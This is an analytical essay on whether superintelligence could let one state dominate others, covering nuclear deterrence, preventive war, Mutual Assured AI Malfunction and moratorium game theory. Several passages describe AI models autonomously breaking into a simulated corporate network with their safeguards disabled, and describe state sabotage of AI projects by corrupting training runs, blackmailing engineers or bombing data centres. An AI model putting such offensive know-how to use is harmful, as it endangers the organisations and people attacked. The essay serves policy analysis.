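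Secrets alone are a poor explanation for some wars. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s while they were unsure what would satisfy Hitler. According to Powell, Britain went to war as it became more certain of Hitler's aims, whereas in the simplest information models a state that knows what its rival wants always prefers concessions to war. Powell also doubts that secrets explain long wars, since the two sides know each other well after a few years of fighting. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Baliga and Sjöström (2026) partly answer this objection in *Long Wars*. They prove that a strong side may have to fight a long war to show its strength, because a weak side could imitate it in a short one.

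Preventive motives are easier to find. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. No one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. This fear made German leaders readier to risk war, but Fearon does not think it produced the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

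The Iraq War of 2003 divided supporters of bargaining theory. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, argued that Washington and Baghdad had deluded themselves, and that the theory ignored domestic interest groups and the cost of governing Iraq after victory. Debs and Monteiro replied that rational leaders could have chosen the same war if they feared a shift in power but were uncertain about it. Lake answered on the blog Duck of Minerva that a rational model that predicts a war is not necessarily the right explanation of it. Lake's argument is stronger, because a model can make the right prediction and still be wrong about how the leaders reached their decision.

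*Why Nations Still Fight* (Lebow 2025) rejects the rational approach altogether. It finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the major uses of force between states since 1945, and argues that leaders often ignored information they needed and already had. In Lebow's earlier data, the states that started wars since 1648 won only about half of them and achieved their political goals in about a quarter. Losing half the time does not prove error, because a state can reasonably gamble on an even chance. The low rate of political success is harder to explain this way. However, historians who know how a war ended may find mistakes too easily.

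Fearon himself supplied evidence for Lebow's view. A rational leader who sees an opponent refuse to back down should conclude that the opponent may be stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had lowered their estimate of their own chances in this way, although they often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

The theory is also of limited use for forecasting. States always have secrets and can never fully guarantee that they will keep an agreement, yet most disputes end without war. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines which disputes turn violent. An analyst can therefore say that a fast shift in power makes war more likely, but can't predict which crisis will start one.

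## Whether superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. If superintelligence gave one state such a lead within a few years, it would cause the kind of fast shift in power that bargaining theory treats as dangerous. Rivals with nuclear weapons would be the hardest to dominate. A state that can destroy an attacker's cities even after losing every battle can still refuse to submit, so a lead is decisive only if it removes that ability.

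### The case for a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the outcome depends mainly on how long AI takes to rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and on how far the leading project is ahead of the next. In past technological races, the gap ranged from months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If the rise took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had begun, whereas several projects would probably advance together if it took decades.

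Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* tried to show how a state that led in superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed rival. He expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and he compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage. He thinks a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is very fast.

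The comparison shows that better technology can decide a conventional war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built its guided bombs and trained people to use them. By contrast, a state with a new lead in AI would at first have mostly designs. Aschenbrenner answers the nuclear objection by claiming that a state with superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

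Fearon disputes this in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that the leading state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and that AI is unlikely to provide either.

### Breaking into military computers

To disarm a rival by hacking, an attacker would have to enter many separate military systems, stay unnoticed and disable them all at a chosen moment. The damage would also have to last. Fearon points out that a defender could eventually restore its command links, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government first.

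Defenders can disconnect vital systems from outside networks (air-gapping), keep spare communication channels, and protect orders with printed tables of random codes. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) considers hacking the most plausible area for AI to far outperform people, but says that no AI could reliably get around an air gap. The claim about air gaps is probably too strong, since Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on portable drives. Still, damaging one plant over many months is far easier than silencing every nuclear command post at once.

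AI's hacking ability is rising quickly. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network, and the testers had not planted any way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models devised new techniques to take over the network's protected research section. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

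The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, as a state attacking with its own model presumably would. Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack, since the network had automated protection but no security team, and one of the usual Windows defences was off. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test did not show AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. In a separate test on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top category.

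Breaking into a well-built office network now takes few resources, at least when nobody is monitoring it. A nuclear command system has isolated equipment and people on duty, and an attacker would need to defeat all of these on the first attempt. A defender could also use the same models to find and repair its own weaknesses. We therefore can't tell from the test whether AI could disarm a nuclear power.

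Fearon adds that if each side could hack the other, war might even become slightly less likely, because neither could be sure that its own complicated operations would work. If only one side could hack the other, its conventional forces could gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines and imagines millions of mouse-sized drones slipping into a country to sabotage its nuclear forces. The attacker would have to locate almost every weapon at the same time and destroy it before anyone could fire it.

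Suppose, using invented numbers, that the defender has 50 submarines and launchers, and that the strike on each one independently has a 95% chance of success. The chance of destroying all 50 is then 0.95^50, or about 8%. If each strike has a 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 50 rises to about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance that at least one survives. One submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

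The outcomes of real strikes would be correlated, because one breakthrough in sensors might expose a whole fleet and one software fault might ruin the whole attack. Fearon stresses that nobody can rehearse such an attack at full scale, so he doubts that even a superintelligent adviser could reliably estimate its chances of success.

The defender can also make the search harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air or hiding weapons underground. Fearon notes that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. He also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining signals from many sensors to pick out the real weapons may be too hard for any computer.

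*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, challenges the assumption that the defender could keep up. It predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading state could then prepare a disarming strike faster than a weaker rival could build countermeasures. This is a serious objection, because Fearon's argument depends on the defender responding in time. But the leading state would need a long lead in factories as well as software, and a decoy may cost much less than the equipment needed to recognise it. Fearon accepts that AI might weaken today's nuclear forces, and that a hurried effort to restore them could be dangerous.

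### Missile defence

A state that could not destroy its rival's missiles might try to shoot them down instead, but it would have to stop nearly all of them. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders stopped about 99% of some 300 drones and missiles. Those weapons carried ordinary explosives. If a defence stopped 99% of 300 nuclear warheads, about three would still get through.

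Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon replies that the other side could add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A state could also smuggle weapons into place before a war, as Ukraine did with the drones it used against airfields deep inside Russia. AI would have to block these routes too, and Fearon doubts that it could with any certainty.

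### New weapons

Aschenbrenner also expects weapons that nobody can yet describe, perhaps including a way to disable nuclear bombs remotely. Fearon objects that if writers can assume AI has any power that physics allows, no defence will ever be good enough and there is little left to discuss. He adds that racing for such power would not make sense, since people could not safely trust their own leaders with it. He prefers to start from what no intelligence could do. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two lines of attack, an AI can't learn the choice before the order goes out.

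To let one state dominate the rest, a new weapon would have to work with little testing, reach the armed forces in large numbers and prevent nuclear retaliation. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the Spanish also had many thousands of local allies and benefited from a smallpox epidemic, which partly supports the sceptics. Neither side has much evidence, since Fearon can't show that known countermeasures would stop an unknown weapon and Aschenbrenner can't show that the weapon is possible.

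### Economic growth

Aschenbrenner thinks the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year if AI automated most labour. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 4%, the first will be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. Before 1945, an advantage that large would usually have been enough to win a war.

Fearon offers North Korea as a counterexample. Its population is 7% of that of the United States and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American pressure has not made it give them up. He compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poorer state may therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

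Some scholars doubt that nuclear weapons restrain states this much. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews four books that challenge the theory that mutual deterrence reduces competition and makes war less likely. The books try to explain why nuclear powers have pursued ambitious military and foreign policies anyway. Such competition need not contradict Fearon's narrower claim that a nuclear power cannot safely be conquered.

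Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from them. It might also help in a dispute with a nuclear rival over land the rival doesn't consider vital. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also expected AI to bring large economic and military advantages, but thought fear of nuclear reprisal would limit how far a state could use them. One state might therefore dominate much of the world while still having to bargain with its nuclear rivals.

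### Fighting a capable opponent

Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win a major conventional war easily, because a capable enemy avoids being predictable. For example, if a defender secretly guards one of two roads, chosen at random, even a perfectly intelligent attacker who takes one of them will meet the guard half the time.

Germany's conquest of France in 1940 relied on a successful deception, but it was also a gamble. If French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. A superintelligence might have found the best available gamble, but it could not have removed the risk.

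Weisiger also doubts that speed would be decisive. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Any system that works especially well becomes a target, so an army needs factories to keep replacing it. Even a complete victory may not bring political control. The United States had ample military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted.

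This argument is persuasive for a war between two modern armies. But unpredictability helps a defender only if the defender has several workable options, and an army outclassed everywhere may have none. Weisiger agrees that AI would widen the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones. Much therefore depends on whether the leader's rival could adapt within months, as Ukraine does, or would be outclassed, as Iraq was in 1991.

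### How long a lead would last

A rival that can copy the leader's AI has a better chance of adapting. Aschenbrenner himself warned that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could easily steal their most important methods. If China stole a finished automated researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and might move faster by taking fewer precautions. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to learn its secrets by spying and then use the technology better.

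Developers can also copy a better model without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States used about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. That difference alone would give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes roughly half of that gap.

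Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that they trail the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the more recent jumps.

Copying has therefore shortened the American lead without erasing it. A six-month lead could matter greatly if AI were improving itself quickly, though it would matter little in an ordinary arms race. A company could keep its best model private, which would prevent distillation but not theft.

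A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of Horinger's cooling equipment to estimate how much power it could use, and sales figures to estimate which chips it held. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000.

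The gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between these two sites. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with great uncertainty, so Horinger would account for only about 3% of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance in its worldwide sample and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. The countries are closer still in the power capacity of data centres of all kinds, with 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, 2026).

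The gap also depends on American policy. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

Even a precise count of chips would not show which state could dominate the others. More chips can run more automated researchers, but those researchers might still not find every submarine. Companies also own most of the American chips, and Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private laboratory.

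### Acting on a fear that may be wrong

Even if the sceptics are right, a mistaken belief could start a war, as Mueller warned. Weisiger accepts that military AI could destabilise politics if leaders believed exaggerated claims about it. Fearon thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

Better measurements may not calm these fears. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, even though tests had consistently shown that Chinese models were months behind.

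In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates, without giving a calculation, that a country that was alone in developing superintelligence would have a better than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks this creates a severe commitment problem. One reader who had studied the same question put the chance below 10%, arguing that almost none of the proposed military capabilities would reliably prevent nuclear retaliation.

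The lower estimate seems more reasonable for a lead of a few months, because many things would have to go right in a disarming strike. It is harder to defend for a lead of several years backed by automated factories, since the rival's countermeasures might come too late. A government that believed it had even a 10% chance of permanently losing its independence would have reason to be alarmed.

The same reader thought most governments would be too sceptical to see a rival's superintelligence as grounds for an attack. Another reader expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that grew slowly and out of sight. In that case, rivals might react as they did to the spread of computers through each other's armed forces, rather than as they did to the atomic bomb.

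## Preventive war and sabotage between great powers

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that AI now does nearly all the research at an American laboratory, and that the time between new models is shrinking. China's leaders conclude that the United States will have superintelligence within a year or two and could then impose its will on them. They have to choose a response before they can find out whether they are right.

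Rival powers could try to catch up with an American superintelligence project by buying or stealing whatever would help their own laboratories. They could bargain, asking Washington to stop, slow down or share the technology. They could sabotage the project, for example by corrupting a training run, blackmailing an engineer or cutting the power to a data centre. Or they could openly attack the data centres with missiles.

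States would lose the least by bargaining if promises were binding. But Delaney points out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any treaty it had signed beforehand and nobody could stop it, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem.

At least one analyst has urged the United States to consider striking China's data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first.

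### What would make an attack worthwhile

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked when the temptation to attack would be strongest. Their framework for RAND, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger.

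An example with invented numbers shows how the variables interact. Suppose a government counts losing its independence as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war as a loss of 300. Sabotage would stop the rival's project 30% of the time and carry a 1% risk of nuclear war, while an open attack would stop it 50% of the time and carry a 10% risk. The table gives the government's expected loss from each choice.

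| Chance that the rival would dominate it | Do nothing | Sabotage | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6.5 | 32.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 17 | 40 |
| 90% | 90 | 66 | 75 |

Sabotage is better than doing nothing once a government puts the chance of domination above 10%, but an attack is better than doing nothing only above 60%. Sabotage is therefore the more likely danger over a wide range of beliefs. But if the rival protected its computers so well that sabotage worked only 5% of the time, a government that put the chance at 90% would do better to attack.

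Judged by these four variables, the United States and China looked unlikely to fight a preventive war in 2026. The American lead in AI was probably a matter of months. Bombs could destroy data centres but not the knowledge of how to build the models, and either country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The two had also avoided war with each other for decades despite their dispute over Taiwan. The expected shift in power could change fastest of the four, since it depends on what leaders believe about the next few years.

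Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In the Chinese scenario above, by contrast, the state that is behind attacks. A likely reason for their conclusion is that a state with AGI would have better weapons and defences, so it would lose less by attacking than the state that is behind, even though the latter has more to fear.

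In their analysis, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the first state to get it will stay ahead. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant also seems reckless.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised an imaginary American government. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is some evidence that such beliefs matter, but these were recommendations in a game, and a president would face far more pressure to be careful.

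### Two earlier decisions

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb that could destroy Israel. Several senior advisers opposed the raid, including the head of military intelligence. But Begin expected the reactor to start up soon, and bombing it after that might spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel had to hit only one exposed target, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, could do little to retaliate.

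The raid destroyed the Osirak reactor but may have strengthened Iraq's weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Saddam Hussein responded with a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium, which continued until the Gulf War of 1991.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the next year found the case for an attack weak. A small Chinese arsenal would hardly change the balance against a country with thousands of warheads. American planners also could not be sure they had found every plant, and bombing the known ones would probably only delay the programme.

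In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers rejected an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had misunderstood the programme, expecting a plutonium bomb when China's used enriched uranium. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

In 1981, Israel's leaders expected a far greater loss from a nuclear-armed Iraq than American leaders had expected from a nuclear-armed China in 1964, and they thought one raid could prevent it. In a race to superintelligence, leaders might fear for their country's survival, as Begin did, while knowing as little about their target as American planners knew about China's nuclear program. But neither Iraq nor China had nuclear weapons to retaliate with at the time, and no state has yet launched a preventive war against a nuclear-armed great power.

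### Why racing could bring on an attack

American supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions and argue that racing therefore invites a Chinese attack to stop the American project. If China's leaders agree with the Americans about the technology, they must regard such a project as a threat to their country's survival.

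A nuclear exchange with the United States would also threaten China's survival, but Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation would be only a possibility, whereas American dominance would seem nearly certain if the project went ahead.

They consider three conditions under which the United States could race without a large risk of war. China might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then the main reason to race would disappear. Washington might conceal its progress, but a rival could watch construction, energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or China might think its own chance of winning was good enough to leave the American project alone. That would require a very close race, which would leave no spare time for safety, though supporters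 of racing often say a lead would provide that time.

If China can steal the research, the American lead may vanish. But preventing theft gives China more reason to attack, and tight security would probably concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy.

Winning the race to superintelligence without a war would bring other dangers. Katzke and Futerman argue that one state could get far enough ahead of all its rivals to do this only if AI improved extremely fast, which is also when people would find it hardest to control. Even an obedient superintelligence could give the few people who commanded it as much power over Americans as over foreigners.

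The argument works well against someone who holds both assumptions, but much less well against someone who wants a modest lead in ordinary AI or who thinks nuclear weapons will still deter a superintelligent rival. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game as evidence that an attack is likely. In it, states losing the race regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game may capture how people reason about a race, but its players did not risk the destruction of their own cities.

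### Reasons to hold back, and the route through Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would act so quickly on such reasoning. Leaders have never dealt with a superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Even if they took it seriously, cyberattacks might not be enough to end a rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government ordering an air strike, since that would mean going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless commercial work.

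Rendall and colleagues don't rule out a preventive attack. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a smaller shift in power than superintelligence might bring. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The disbelief in superintelligence that now protects the peace could therefore disappear quickly, leaving little time to negotiate. That disbelief may also lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of their own AI.

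A war over AI could also begin in Taiwan, even if neither side decided to attack the other's laboratories. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war, because each side would have a new reason to care who controlled the island and might mistake an ordinary military exercise for an attempt to cut off its chips.

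A war over Taiwan seems the more believable route, because China and the United States already prepare for one and their leaders could fight it without believing in superintelligence. But a blockade would be a poor way to stop a nearly complete American project, because it would cut off new chips while leaving the installed ones running. Taiwan would matter most in a race that lasted years, with each side still building data centres.

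### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists would rather use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and because each great power knows this, none of them tries.

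Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals have reason to stop a state from building superintelligence even if its intentions are good. If the state kept control of the system, rivals would be at its mercy, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. They think sabotage is relatively easy, and that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the AI powers' situation.

The threats form an escalation ladder. States would begin by spying, then turn to covert sabotage, such as having an insider spoil a training run. If that failed, they could openly use cyberweapons against a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb it. The earlier steps are meant to make bombing unnecessary. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make this ladder clear to one another, develop better cyberweapons for disabling AI projects, and build large data centres far from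 cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also recommends that they agree on which projects are threatening and which are acceptable.

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but it threatens a much smaller loss. A country that launches nuclear missiles can expect its own cities to be destroyed, however well its attack goes, while a state that races to build superintelligence stands to lose a data centre and perhaps a year's work. It may think that risk worth taking, especially if it expects to hide the project or finish before anyone reacts.

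MAIM can keep the peace only if each state can see how far its rivals have progressed, remains able to disable their projects, and knows what would provoke sabotage. A state whose project is sabotaged must also accept the loss rather than rebuild in secret or retaliate.

### Whether the threat would work

Peter Wildeford and Delaney were among the first to dispute the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in an essay arguing that mutual sabotage probably won't work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was another early critic of the comparison. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also disputed it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Critics of MAIM have concentrated on four weaknesses.

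Progress in AI is hard to observe because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the programs inside have found a better way to train AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers a rise to superintelligence that takes months or years, which would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could catch China off guard, though this would be surprising after fairly steady progress.

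It is also unclear what AI development should be off limits to a state. A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI improves a little with each model, and the same data centre may serve office workers by day and train the next model at night. If the limit is set too low, states will sabotage ordinary products, but if it is too high, the leading AI may already be able to protect itself by the time a state crosses it.

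Sabotage might only delay the project, as the raid on Osirak delayed Iraq. The engineers would keep what they had learned, and copies of the model might survive elsewhere. A delay of a few months could still matter in a close race, because it might let the second state catch up, but it would matter much less against a rival that was years ahead.

The most serious objection is that an attack on the territory of a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. Armies already treat data centres as targets: Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. Bombing a data centre in Virginia in peacetime would be more likely to escalate, because the sites Iran hit were not on American soil and the two countries were already fighting.

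Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics later in 2025. They argued that deterrence has often worked without clear red lines, and that states should watch for an intelligence explosion. A saboteur could also strike repeatedly to cause further delays. They held that MAIM recognises a tension that already exists between states. In their view, states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, so some form of threat is unavoidable.

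The reply about blurred lines is only partly convincing. Nuclear deterrence worked despite vague lines because both sides had strong reasons to stay well away from them, but AI companies earn money by getting closer every month. The reply about repeated strikes is better, but each strike would give the target another chance to retaliate. Covert sabotage may also fail to deter, because a laboratory whose training run fails for no obvious reason may fix the fault and carry on without realising that anyone meant to warn it.

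MAIM is more plausible as a description of how states will behave than as a plan for restraining them. States probably will spy on and sabotage one another's AI projects if they become frightened enough, but it is much less certain that this would deter anyone.

### Making attack less necessary

Governments could reduce the danger by making their AI projects harder to destroy. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash's work for RAND recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Attacks would then be harder and achieve less. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, arguing that the United States should prepare to withstand whatever rivals do with AI and concentrate on avoiding disaster, whichever country is ahead.

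This advice conflicts with MAIM, which needs each side's projects to stay vulnerable. Protection would calm a government that fears sabotage, but it might alarm a rival that was counting on sabotage as its last defence. Whether protection makes war less likely depends on how much the rival fears domination. A rival that thinks domination is unlikely will probably give up on attacking, but one that thinks it is almost certain may switch from cyberattacks to missiles, as in the example with invented numbers.

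Michael Mazarr of RAND also rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. For this to work, each side would have to believe that the other would not exploit a lead.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might persuade its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if American AI made doing so easy. Patell and Guest emphasise that the promise need not be perfectly believable. A rival may be unsure whether superintelligence would allow domination, whether the United States will get it, and whether Washington would use it that way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival puts these chances at 40%, 50% and 50%, which makes the overall chance of domination 10%. If American reassurance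 cut the last figure to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 4%, and that might be enough to prevent an attack. The promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

A public pledge would probably not be enough. A government has reason to keep its word only if breaking it would do the government more harm than good, and the gains from dominating the world could be enormous. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and the adversary would no longer be strong enough to do so. The next president might also have different aims, or the same president's aims might change once nobody could resist.

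Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to make domination difficult as well as embarrassing. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide its AI's behaviour, change who may authorise certain military uses, or build hardware that prevents AI from having some abilities. They think restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power, but easier under realistic uncertainty.

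That judgement seems fair, though the strongest measures are also the hardest for outsiders to check. China could read a published rule requiring an American AI to respect its borders, but it couldn't easily tell whether the army's copy contained the same rule. Giving up an advantage to look less threatening does at least have a precedent. Patell and Guest note that at some points in the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

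Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments share better ways to control AI with their rivals, which they could do without a treaty. A government has reason to do this because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would also show that a government was not trying to win at any cost, but it would do little to reassure a rival that feared the United States would use a perfectly controlled AI against it.

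### When self-interest could lead to a moratorium

Supporters of a race often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Both sides racing and both sides stopping are then stable outcomes, so the task is to move from the first to the second.

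In one example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence despite knowing that this might end humanity. It would stop if a treaty with inspections cut the chance of a secret Chinese project below 10%. Selfish states can therefore agree on a moratorium if each thinks that building superintelligence is riskier than trusting the other not to cheat.

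This assumes that safety is the only reason either state would want superintelligence. A government that also hoped for great wealth or world leadership would demand a lower risk of cheating before it stopped, and one that thought it could control its AI would be very unlikely to stop. Cooperation also depends on shared danger in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026). In the basic version of its model, a game played once between the United States and China, each side sabotages the other. Cooperation becomes possible when the model adds dangers that threaten both and build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to others.

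The trust a moratorium requires depends on how much a state loses if the other side cheats. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this trust dilemma with payoffs. Each side gets 10 if both stop and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, though these two appear to be swapped in their table. If q is the chance that the other side keeps its word, stopping is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Stopping is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even very imperfect inspections would be enough.

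But a state that expects its rival to dominate it would hardly set the payoff for being left behind at 0, just below the payoff for a race it considers extremely dangerous. If being left behind is worth −50 and the other payoffs stay the same, q must be above 86%. Katzke and Futerman are right that verification need not be perfect, but their numbers make it look too easy. The more decisive superintelligence would be, the more each side loses if the other cheats.

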